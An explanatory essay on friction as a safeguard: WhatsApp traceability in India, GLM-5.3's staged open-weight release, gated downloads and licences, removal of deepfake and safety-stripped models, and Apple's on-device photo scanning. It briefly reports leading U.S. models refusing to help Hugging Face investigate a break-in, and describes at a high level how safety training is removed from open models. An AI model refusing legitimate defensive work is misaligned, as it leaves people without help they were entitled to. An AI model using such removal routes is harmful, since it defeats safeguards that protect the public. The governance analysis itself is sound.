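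Some people worry that once an app tracks forwards at all, governments will demand that it track who made them. India has made such a demand. Under Rule 4(2) of its 2021 information technology rules, a court or an authorised government body can order a large messaging service to reveal who first sent a message, the "first originator", according to Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?*.

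WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, arguing that it violated constitutional rights including privacy and free expression. The government replied that no fundamental right is absolute, according to SCC Online's *Whatsapp challenges Intermediary Rules, says traceability will break end-to-end encryption* (2021). The government also said it needed the power only for "very serious offenses" such as threats to the security of the state, Tech Observer's *WhatsApp moves Delhi High Court to challenge new IT rules* (2021) reported.

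The government's assurance limits whose identity officials may learn, but WhatsApp would still have to keep a link between every message that might be forwarded and the person who first sent it, because it cannot know in advance which messages a court will ask about. The existing counter keeps no such link. Message franking is also much narrower than tracing, because it is used only when a recipient reports a message, while tracing could expose someone the recipient has never met.

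WhatsApp told the court that traceability could put journalists and activists at risk and might stop clients from confiding in their lawyers, according to Bar and Bench's *Making messages traceable is against privacy, free speech*. Cryptographers have proposed a compromise in which the sender stays anonymous unless a message is forwarded a set number of times. This would protect most private conversations, but a whistleblower whose true story went viral could still be identified.

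Tracing a message's originator fails in the same way as counting its forwards. Someone who saves a picture from another app and sends it on WhatsApp is its first sender there, although somebody else made it. A person who copies a rumour into a new message starts a new chain in their own name. A careful propagandist could get others to do this, and an order to find the originator would then lead the police to one of them.

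The Indian case gives only limited support to the worry about counters. The rule would apply equally to a service that did not count forwards, and the government justifies it by the need to investigate crime.

The court has still not decided the case. At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, said that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes" (Money9, *If told to break encryption will pack up WhatsApp warns govt*). The judges postponed the case until that August to wait for related cases to reach them (Supreme Today, *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules*, 2024). In *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?*, Naregal (2026) described the challenge as still pending and looked to *Podchasov v. Russia* for guidance, a European Court of Human Rights judgment that does not bind Indian courts.

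WhatsApp was still fighting the rule at the start of December 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026). It was also resisting a separate Indian requirement to tie messaging accounts to the SIM cards in users' phones, and the government had given it until December 31 to comply.

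## Friction in obtaining and running open-weight models

WhatsApp can add friction each time someone forwards a message, because every forward goes through the app. The provider of an open model handles the weights only once, when distributing them. Anyone who downloads them can then run the model for years and give copies to others, and the file doesn't record how many times it has been copied. Friction can still apply at five points: before the provider publishes the weights, when someone downloads them, on websites that host modified copies, when someone rents computers to run the model, and in the cost of the hardware.

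### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a provider first offers a model on its own servers to a few users, then to more, and publishes the weights last, if at all. Tse and colleagues note that this lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt the model at each stage.

Z.AI released its programming model GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability developed faster than Z.AI had expected. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly above the best closed models in Z.AI's comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 78.0 for the best closed model.

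Z.AI announced the model on 14 August and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The table shows what Z.AI could observe while hosting the model and what it lost by publishing the weights.

| Stage | Who had the model | What Z.AI could observe | What Z.AI could do about misuse |
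|---|---|---|---|
| Partner access, from 14 August | Selected security organisations, in controlled environments | Who the partners were and what they tried | Withdraw access or change the model |
| Paid access, from 14 August | Subscribers and business customers | Accounts, requests, answers and patterns across accounts | Refuse requests, suspend accounts or change the model for everyone |
| Open weights, from 28 August | Anyone | Download totals and the modified copies that people chose to publish | Nothing about existing copies, except offer a corrected version |

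Z.AI delayed only the weights, so the partners did not get to use the model before everyone else. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use the model, and SemiAnalysis lists Z.AI's API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model, as another way to use it. An attacker could have subscribed on the first day, but Z.AI could have read the attacker's requests and closed the account.

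According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.AI said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published.

By early September, the model's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Download counts are a poor measure of use, and the count of retrained versions probably misses any made for criminal purposes, since the people who make them are unlikely to publish and label them.

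It is hard to tell whether the two-week delay made anyone safer. Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The delay helped if the software's maintainers repaired many of these flaws before 28 August, but figures from launch day cannot show whether they did. Z.AI was also holding back only the additional training in GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public.

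A researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later published its risk framework jointly with Z.AI, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but the delay still set a precedent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A company can keep such a requirement in place for as long as it hosts the model.

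### How Thinking Machines decides when to release

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the U.S. laboratory Thinking Machines, proposes a more cautious sequence. A provider would begin with limited access on its own servers, widen it to the public under monitoring, and release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. In between, customers could retrain the model without downloading it, and the provider could still monitor them and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation.

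Z.AI gave a release date in advance. Thinking Machines wants each step toward release to depend on what the previous one revealed and on how well defenders have prepared, and it does not guarantee that it will ever release the weights. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify a step or how to measure defenders' readiness. Until it does, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it made a decision out of caution or convenience.

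Thinking Machines' own first release was less gradual. The company published the full weights of its Inkling model at launch but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Before releasing the models, it gave four outside organisations early access to look for dangerous behaviour. It also retrained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, since an attacker could do the same. These copies gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open models already available to download.

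This test is sensible for one release, but it becomes easier to pass over time. Once GLM-5.3 was public, another model with equal hacking ability would add little risk, so the least cautious developer can make the test easier for all the others. Governments have not set a common standard. Özcan and colleagues argue for tiered release partly because rules on how, when and whether to publish weights have fallen behind the technology. Tech Policy Press reports that the US government's review of new models before release appears to leave out open-weight ones.

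### Gated downloads and licences

A gated download makes people do something before they receive the weights, such as accept terms, give their name and employer, or explain what they want the model for. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a light version for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, in which a gate on Hugging Face records each person's agreement to an acceptable use policy. CFG, a European think tank, suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

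A gate controls access only to the copy behind it. Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence allows redistribution, so someone who accepts the policy can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0 also grants rights too broadly to be compatible with a list of forbidden uses. Someone who accepts the policy may have made a separate promise to follow it, but anyone who gets the model from that person has not. *Apertus 1.5* does not claim that its arrangements are legally sufficient.

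It is unclear how much gating reduces misuse. Comparing downloads of a gated model with downloads of its ungated copies would give a rough idea of how many people avoid the gate, but would not show what they do with the model.

Some developers use the licence to restrict what people may do with a model. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), courts have not tested these clauses. Developers have not used them consistently either. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use. The clauses may also be hard to enforce, because licences usually rely on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects a model's weights.

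Licence restrictions also disappear as people modify and republish models. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2025. It used labels and descriptions to work out which models were derived from which others. It then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses, through up to ten generations of retraining, merging, compression and other changes.

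The share of descendants that still publicly showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, 59% would show one after one generation, 35% after two and 12% after four. Xu and colleagues also found that an outsider could tell from public evidence what terms applied to 38% of models after one generation and 9% after seven, though the share rose above half at some points in between.

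Licence restrictions fade because a retrained model keeps the original's abilities automatically, while the person who uploads it has to restate the licence. WhatsApp's forwarding label similarly disappears when someone saves a video and sends it as new. Restrictions last better in ordinary software on PyPI, a repository of Python programs, where each package lists the others it needs in machine-readable form. The average strictness of licences there fell by about half in the first step but then levelled off.

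Xu and colleagues simulated several rules Hugging Face could use to make uploaders label their models properly. A rule that every model inherits its parent's terms had no effect when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of the unlabelled models, and it extended auditing to deep family trees only when enforcement was nearly complete. Many of those trees contain no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. At 75% enforcement, most of the evidence had disappeared after about 20 generations on average, up from seven, although individual simulations ranged from eight to more than 30. Some of this gain arose because the simulated rule treated models with no traceable terms as restricted.

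The audit measured licence terms, not how people used the models. Someone can delete a restriction and still use the model harmlessly, or keep the restriction and ignore it. The audit also excluded repositories with restricted access, so its results cannot show whether restricting access helps preserve licence terms.

Licences written specially for AI models, many of which forbid uses such as surveillance, rarely carry over to the finished application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that these licences survived in 4.2% of cases when developers built a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software repositories kept the licences' obligations. By either figure, a person using the application would almost never see the original terms.

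### Removing models built for abuse

A hosting platform can delete models that break its rules, which is stronger enforcement than a licence provides. Much of the harmful material consists of small add-ons that let an existing image generator depict a particular person. Making an add-on can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai, a popular site for image models, that their creators had tagged as depicting a celebrity. People downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 2,083 deepfake models in a closer analysis of two families of image generators on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

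Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it showed, yet the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could therefore stay within Civitai's rules by choosing non-sexual sample images.

Civitai enforced its rules about children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic images of minors. Platforms can apparently keep a category of model off their sites by screening uploads, though the people they turn away may go elsewhere.

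Banning a few prolific uploaders might also reduce the supply. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. A ban would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues did not track availability after removals, so their counts provide a baseline for future study but do not measure the effect of removals.

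For language models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) concludes that deleting the original model barely affects availability. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face with their safety training removed and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. That is about 2.4 copies per original, often under other people's accounts. But 10a Labs inferred its conclusion from the number of copies and did not compare availability before and after a removal. The copies are also unevenly spread. One producer's 192 models accounted for roughly 1,800 of them, so deleting a less popular original might remove the only version.

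Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against those accounts would affect far more copies than acting against the thousand or more people who make the originals. It could also remove a lot of legitimate work, because one of the three had compressed more than 26,000 models, most of which still had their safety training.

The best sign that friction matters is that people published more models with their safety training removed once removing it became easier. In late 2025, a free tool reduced the work to a single command. The average number of these models published each month rose from about 89 over the previous 22 months to about 338 over the next four and a half. The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models. Models made without it also came out faster than before, so interest must have been growing for other reasons too.

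### The cost of running a large model

Running a model can be harder than obtaining it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. Cornelißen gives the minimum memory as 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, which implies heavy compression. Even that is far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026).

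Most people who want to run such a model themselves would have to rent the hardware, so cloud companies could check their customers. A cloud company already knows how a customer pays and how many machines they use. Before a large rental, it could also verify the customer's identity and ask what the machines are for, without reading anything on them. A criminal could try to avoid these checks by using a false identity, a reseller or a company in another country. No one knows how many would go to that trouble or how many the checks would deter.

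Checks at cloud companies also miss smaller models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the repositories contained models with three to eight billion parameters, which run on a good laptop. People can also use a larger model without renting a whole machine if a host will run it for them. One commercial service sells access to a model without the usual refusals for $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words). That price is too low to deter misuse, so the host's own rules are the only barrier.

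### Why one download differs from one forward

A forwarding limit can stop a rumour by ensuring that each sharer leads to fewer than one new sharer on average. Modified models spread in a partly similar way, as people copy, compress and recommend them, so removals and upload checks can reduce the number of people who come across one. But someone who has a copy can do harm even if the model spreads no further. A fraudster who spends an extra hour getting past an access restriction can then use the model every day for a year.

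Friction is more likely to deter casual misuse. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of U.S. high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A teenager who can find a suitable model on a well-known site in two minutes might not bother if it took an evening of searching obscure forums. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured effect, though the surge after the single-command tool is consistent with it.

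Making open-weight models harder to obtain or run does little to stop misbehaviour once a company has a model on its own servers. A company that wants its agent to stop deleting records, for example, already has the weights. Staged release, in which the provider hosts the model before releasing the weights, is an exception. If an agent deletes records during the hosted stage, the provider can find the fault in its logs and correct it before anyone downloads a copy.

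### What friction costs legitimate users

A government or a thief might want a list of everyone who has downloaded a model with strong hacking skills, because it is also a list of security researchers. A gated download still reveals less than hosted access, since it shows who obtained the model but not what they asked it. GLM-5.3's first users, by contrast, had to send their requests to Z.AI. An independent body could check people's identities and tell the provider only that they qualify. But if that body then deleted its records, nobody could use them to trace a leaked copy.

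Identity and purpose checks also favour people backed by a recognised institution. A student in a poor country may have neither an employer the provider has heard of nor the money to rent hardware. SemiAnalysis reported that Z.AI had advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits". A provider could offer outsiders free hosted access, but it could withdraw that access, and users could not study the model's internal workings.

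Small firms face a similar disadvantage when a provider picks its early partners. Z.AI reduced this disadvantage by letting open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. That helps them defend their software but not build competing products, an ability that Tech Policy Press counts among the main benefits of open weights.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access moves the danger to places where fewer people can see it. It proposes hardware controls instead, with several countries required to approve any restriction, public logs of each use, and powers that expire unless governments renew them. The argument is strong against a permanent ban on open weights, which would push users towards leaked and unlabelled copies, but weaker against a delay of a few weeks, which most users can wait out.

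Even short delays have a downside, because defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, leading U.S. models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2. Thinking Machines points out that studying open weights directly showed researchers how easily safety training can be removed. Hugging Face (2026), whose business depends on open models, adds that public institutions can adapt them to local data on hardware in their own country.

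Running open-weight models locally also protects the user's privacy. Someone who runs a model on a laptop can ask about an illness or a violent partner without any company receiving the question. A check before download preserves that privacy once the person has the weights, whereas keeping models available only through hosted services indefinitely would remove it for everyone. Deleting a deepfake model from a public site does not affect this user, so the case for removals does not depend on whether identity checks are justified.

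## On-device checks of private messages

An on-device check, which engineers also call client-side scanning, uses software on the user's phone to examine a picture or text before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. The messaging company can then act against particular content without being able to read messages in general, whereas a forwarding limit treats a family photo and an illegal image alike.

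### Who learns the result

Some checks only warn the user. Apple released one called Communication Safety in December 2021. When a child receives or tries to send a picture in Apple's Messages app, a classifier on the phone checks whether it shows nudity. If it seems to, the phone blurs the picture and asks whether the child wants to continue. Apple's original plan (Apple, 2021) also let parents choose to be notified when a child under 13 went ahead. Apple later dropped the notifications, which EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a U.S. digital-rights group) had said would break end-to-end encryption. Pitz, in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, reprints a letter of August 2023 in which Apple said the feature was now on by default for every child account and also covered video.

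Other checks stop the user from sending something, much as some scanners and photocopiers block copying of banknotes. Only the user learns the result, but a mistake does more harm than it would with a warning, because the user cannot override the check. For example, a parent might be unable to send a doctor a photo of a child's rash.

A reporting check sends a report to someone other than the user, such as the messaging company, a child-protection organisation or the police. Unlike a warning, it can lead investigators to an offender, but it can also lead them to an innocent person.

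| Design | Who learns of a match | What a false alarm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user | Make the user tap past a needless warning |
| Blocking | The user | Stop the user from sending a harmless picture |
| Reporting | A company or the state, and not necessarily the user | Expose private pictures to a stranger, close an account or start an investigation |

Warnings and blocks make it hard to keep a list of forbidden pictures secret, because they show the user which pictures match. An offender could use the phone to find out which pictures investigators already know about. A check that reports matches can hide the result from the user.

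### Matching known pictures and recognising new ones

A perceptual hash is a digital fingerprint of a picture that barely changes if a single pixel changes, whereas an ordinary fingerprint changes completely. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. This produces a string of 64 ones and zeros, which a phone can quickly compare with millions of others. Some systems, such as Apple's NeuralHash, require two fingerprints to be identical, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, accept a close match.

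Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, so companies cannot build the list of fingerprints themselves. Organisations with legal permission to keep such images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, supply the fingerprints. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis showing that someone can turn a PhotoDNA fingerprint back into a tiny grey picture, sometimes clear enough to identify a person. Putting an unprotected list on every phone could therefore expose the victims.

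To find pictures that are not yet on a list, a company needs a classifier. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching does, because deciding whether two pictures are of the same kind is harder than testing whether they are the same picture. Unrelated photos rarely have the same fingerprint, but a parent's photo of a baby in the bath may look a lot like an illegal image, and the difference may be who took it and why. Adjusting the classifier to catch more illegal pictures will usually make it flag more innocent ones too. Errors also rise when users' pictures differ from the training examples, and Abelson and colleagues expect this to affect minorities most.

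Text is even harder to check. Europol, the EU's police agency, has used a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues point out that a phone that checked messages against such a list would probably report many hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

In its own tests, Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, which might seem more likely to be mismatched. But the second test was too small to confirm that the error rate for such pictures is as low as for ordinary photos, because finding no errors in 500,000 pictures would be unsurprising even if the true rate were a few per million.

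### Why most of a classifier's alarms could be false

Suppose people send a billion images, of which 10,000 are illegal, and a classifier finds 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 illegal images and 999,990 legal ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Suppose the company instead uses a list containing half of the illegal images. The table gives results for both the false-match rate Apple measured on ordinary photos and the much more cautious rate it assumed when designing its system.

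| Method | Illegal images found | Harmless images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, wrongly flagging 0.1% | 9,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| List, with one false match per million | 5,000 | about 1,000 | 83% |
| List, with three false matches per 100 million | 5,000 | about 30 | 99% |

The main reason for wanting a classifier is that it finds 4,000 more illegal images, some of which may show a child who is still being abused. But reviewers would need about 2,800 hours to check its flags at ten seconds per picture, and nearly all the pictures they looked at would be other people's harmless ones. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier would have to flag harmless images about 100 times less often.

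A company can reduce false alarms by reporting an account only after several matches, but it then misses people who have only a few illegal images.

### Apple's 2021 proposal, step by step

In August 2021 Apple proposed a reporting check that used a list, a private comparison and a minimum number of matches. It would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, rather than messages, although a messaging app could use a similar method. Abelson and colleagues think that announcing it alongside Communication Safety may have confused the public debate. Communication Safety used a classifier and sent Apple nothing, while the iCloud plan used a list and could lead to a report to NCMEC.

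Apple and a shorter guide, Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), describe the process:

1. Apple collects fingerprints of known abuse images. It keeps a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, have each supplied it.
2. Apple encrypts the list and includes the same copy in the operating system of every phone, so it cannot give one person a special list.
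3. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its fingerprint with NeuralHash.
4. The phone compares the fingerprint with the encrypted list using private set intersection, a method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The phone cannot read the answer.
5. The phone seals the answer and a low-resolution copy of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher", and uploads it with the photo.
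6. Apple's servers can open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account passes a threshold, initially about 30 matches. The other vouchers stay sealed.
7. The servers check the low-resolution copies with a second, secret perceptual hash, in case someone has altered harmless pictures to fool the first one.
8. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user can appeal.

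The threshold depends on a technique called secret sharing. A number can be hidden as the point where a straight line crosses the edge of a sheet of graph paper. One point on the line reveals nothing about where it crosses, because a line through that point could run in any direction, but two points fix the line. A more complicated curve can require 30 points. In Apple's design, each matching voucher supplies one point, and the hidden number is a key that opens the vouchers. Decentralized Thoughts (2021), a blog about cryptography and distributed systems, describes the combination as a version of private set intersection that reveals the common items only once there are enough of them. Phones would also upload dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches of anyone below the threshold.

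The second hash would run only on Apple's servers. Educated Guesswork points out that if somebody worked out how to defeat it, Apple could replace it without changing the software on anyone's phone.

### The one-in-a-trillion claim

Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion per year. For that estimate, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one per million photos, more than 30 times the rate it had measured (three in 100 million). It also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest real one.

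At one false match per million photos, someone with *n* photos can expect λ = *n* / 1,000,000 false matches. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least 30 is roughly λ³⁰ × e^(−λ) / 30!. For a library of a million photos, λ is 1 and the chance is far below one in a trillion. It reaches one in a trillion when the library holds between five and six million photos.

However, false matches may not be independent. If one harmless photo matches by accident, 29 nearly identical shots of the same scene might match too. Unless the system counts them as one, the human reviewer is the main protection.

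The calculation also covers only accidental matches. A version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14, and outsiders extracted it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of its publication, other people had deliberately made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Someone might use such pictures to flood Apple with false alarms or to get a particular person reported, but they would also have to defeat the second hash and mislead the reviewer.

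Abelson and colleagues also show that two pairs of unrelated pictures in a collection of 14 million had matching fingerprints by chance. The collection contains about 98 trillion possible pairs, so a few accidental matches are consistent with a very low error rate and are weaker evidence against Apple's figure than they may seem.

Apple never tested its claim on real users' accounts. Fortune (2021) reported in September that Apple was delaying the launch. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, on the same day it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). Apple said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data".

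Apple gave fuller reasons in the letter that Pitz reprints, a reply to a complaint from the child-safety group Heat Initiative. It wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings, and that a tool for finding one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others. In 2021 Apple had promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of images, but two years later it was asking how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political or religious material. Apple had come to share its critics' worry about what governments might ask for, though it did not say that the cryptography had failed.

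### Warning people about debunked images

A phone can also use matching to warn people about false rumours. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020), Reis, Melo, Garimella and Benevenuto proposed that WhatsApp keep a list of fingerprints of images that fact-checkers had found to be false. The user's phone would compare images with the list and flag any match, so WhatsApp would not have to read the messages. Fact-checkers could find images for the list through tiplines, among other sources.

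To estimate how much this might achieve, Reis and colleagues looked for debunked images in public WhatsApp groups from around the time of Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election, and compared the date of each share with the date of the fact-check. In Brazil, 40.7% of the shares came after the image had been debunked, and in India 82.2% did. A list on the phone could have flagged those shares if fact-checkers had added each image promptly and the software had recognised every copy.

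These figures are a better estimate of what a warning could do than the 38.9% from the Checkpoint tipline, because Reis and colleagues started counting only after a fact-checker had answered.

These percentages are still upper bounds. They count only images that fact-checkers debunked at some point, and a list could not flag a false image that nobody had checked. They also describe how many shares a phone could have flagged, not how many people would have changed their minds. Some people would ignore the warning, and others might share the image to mock it.

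### The case against reporting designs

Abelson and colleagues, 14 computer scientists including some of the founders of modern cryptography, have three main objections to reporting checks: whoever controls the list can widen it, users cannot inspect it, and the check searches everyone, whether or not they are suspected of anything. They conclude that such a check is mass surveillance, even though each phone does its own part of the search.

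**The search can be expanded.** The software matches fingerprints regardless of what the images show, so searching for a protest photo instead of an abuse image only requires adding the photo's fingerprint to the list. A software update could extend the search from pictures to text, or from photos being uploaded to the cloud to everything on the phone.

Green Dam, a program that China ordered for all new computers in 2009, is a precedent. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but the program also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam shows that a government can hide a second purpose in a filter. It is less direct evidence about democracies or companies that resist, because the Chinese government was behind the program from the start.

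Apple meant to prevent this by accepting only fingerprints submitted by two organisations under different governments. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same fingerprints. They also note that Apple has given way to governments before, moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

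Apple had a good answer to secret additions to the list. Its reviewers would see that a protest photo was not child abuse and would not report it, so a government would have to corrupt two child-safety organisations and the reviewers. This offers less protection against an open legal order, which could require Apple to change the list, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions together. How much the first claim matters therefore depends on the country and on whether the company would leave the market rather than obey.

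**Users cannot inspect the list.** The pictures behind it are illegal to publish and the fingerprints have to stay secret, so users can only trust the organisations that supply the fingerprints. Apple planned to publish a short code for each version of the list, which people could compare with the code on their own phones. It also planned to let outside auditors check that the list contained only fingerprints that both organisations had supplied.

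This would have shown that everyone had the same list and that Apple had added nothing to it, but not what was in the pictures. Protected hardware of the kind used for sealed inference has the same limitation, since it can prove which software is running but not whether somebody put the wrong picture on a list.

**On-device checks search everyone without suspicion.** Police normally need a court's permission to tap a phone, and a wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 on average in 2020. Abelson and colleagues see the expense as a safeguard because it forces investigators to choose their targets. A check on every phone would make searches cheap and wouldn't require investigators to choose a target.

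A defender can reply that Apple's design would have revealed nothing about people below the threshold, and that a search harms someone's privacy only if somebody learns something from it. Abelson and colleagues think the harm starts earlier, when a device that people treat as their own begins to work for the police and they become more careful about what they write or photograph. They do not measure how many people would behave differently. Even if few would, the defender's reply holds only while the list and the threshold stay as promised, so it depends on the answers to the other two claims.

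Abelson and colleagues also doubt that the benefit would be large. People can alter images so that matching misses them, and a check inside one app can't catch those who move to another. Putting the check in the operating system would solve that problem but create a worse one, because a fault there could expose everything on the phone. A fault of this kind in Green Dam let any website its users visited take control of their computers.

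For these reasons, careful offenders will probably escape detection. But many offenders are careless, and companies still find large numbers of known images on services that scan openly.

### How far the replies go

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer answer part of the second claim in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). They designed three cryptographic tools for a service that matches pictures against a secret list:

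- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and anyone can check that the service is using the list they approved.
- The service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is.
- Users eventually learn if the system has wrongly matched one of their pictures.

The first tool is only as reliable as the groups that approve the list. With the second, a human-rights group could ask for proof that a famous photo of the Tiananmen Square protests was not on the list. This would help with any picture somebody thought to ask about, but not with an obscure photo of a local dissident. The third tool would tell people about an error only after it had happened. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer accept that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list or the software. Their tools also don't answer the third claim, because a service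 with an honest list would still search everyone's messages.

Warning-only designs hold up better against that claim because only the user learns the result. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds no matter whom the software notifies, which seems too strong. If a phone wrongly blurs a holiday photo and notifies nobody else, it has not given the police anything or put its owner under suspicion.

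An update could later make a warning feature report what it detects. A company could also add a reporting check to a phone that has never shown a warning. The warning feature makes reporting easier to add, because the classifier is already on the phone and users are used to it. Even then, the company would have to add a way to send the results out, which security researchers might notice.

Warning about rumours also avoids the secrecy problem. Fact-checkers publish their verdicts, so each entry could link to an explanation that users can read and dispute. A government that controlled the fact-checkers could still add true stories that embarrassed it, but people could see that it had done so.

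Warnings do little to stop two adults who want to exchange abuse images, since both would ignore them. Apple intended Communication Safety to protect children from grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. Apple's letter gives no figures on how often children heed the warning, so it is unclear how well the feature protects them.

Child-protection organisations argue for detection that leads to reports. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation wrote in November 2025 that matching known images was effective, already in use and protected privacy. The article also mentions a Spanish diplomat's account that civil-society groups found more than 1,000 child sexual abuse videos on TikTok. In Pfefferkorn's survey, most respondents who handled known abuse images found scanning more useful than user reports.

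Facebook made more than 20 million reports of suspected child abuse material in 2020. But Abelson and colleagues say there were no proper statistics on what followed, and they ask the authorities to publish how many cases led to investigations, prosecutions and convictions. Without those figures, the number of reports shows that scanning finds a lot of material, but not how many children it protects or how much of that protection would be lost without scanning. Most of this evidence also comes from services that can read what users send, so it supports matching in general more than matching on phones.

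### The law in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights considered encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information for decrypting the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, brought the case against Russia.

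The court found that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence. It held that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it could force a company to weaken protection for all its users.

The judgment did not decide whether a check on the phone is lawful. Opponents can argue that such a check also exposes everyone to catch a few. Supporters can answer that it does not affect the encryption keys, and that a check that only warns the user discloses nothing. The opponents' argument is stronger against a compulsory check that reports what it finds than against a warning that users can turn off, because the court was concerned about people under no suspicion.

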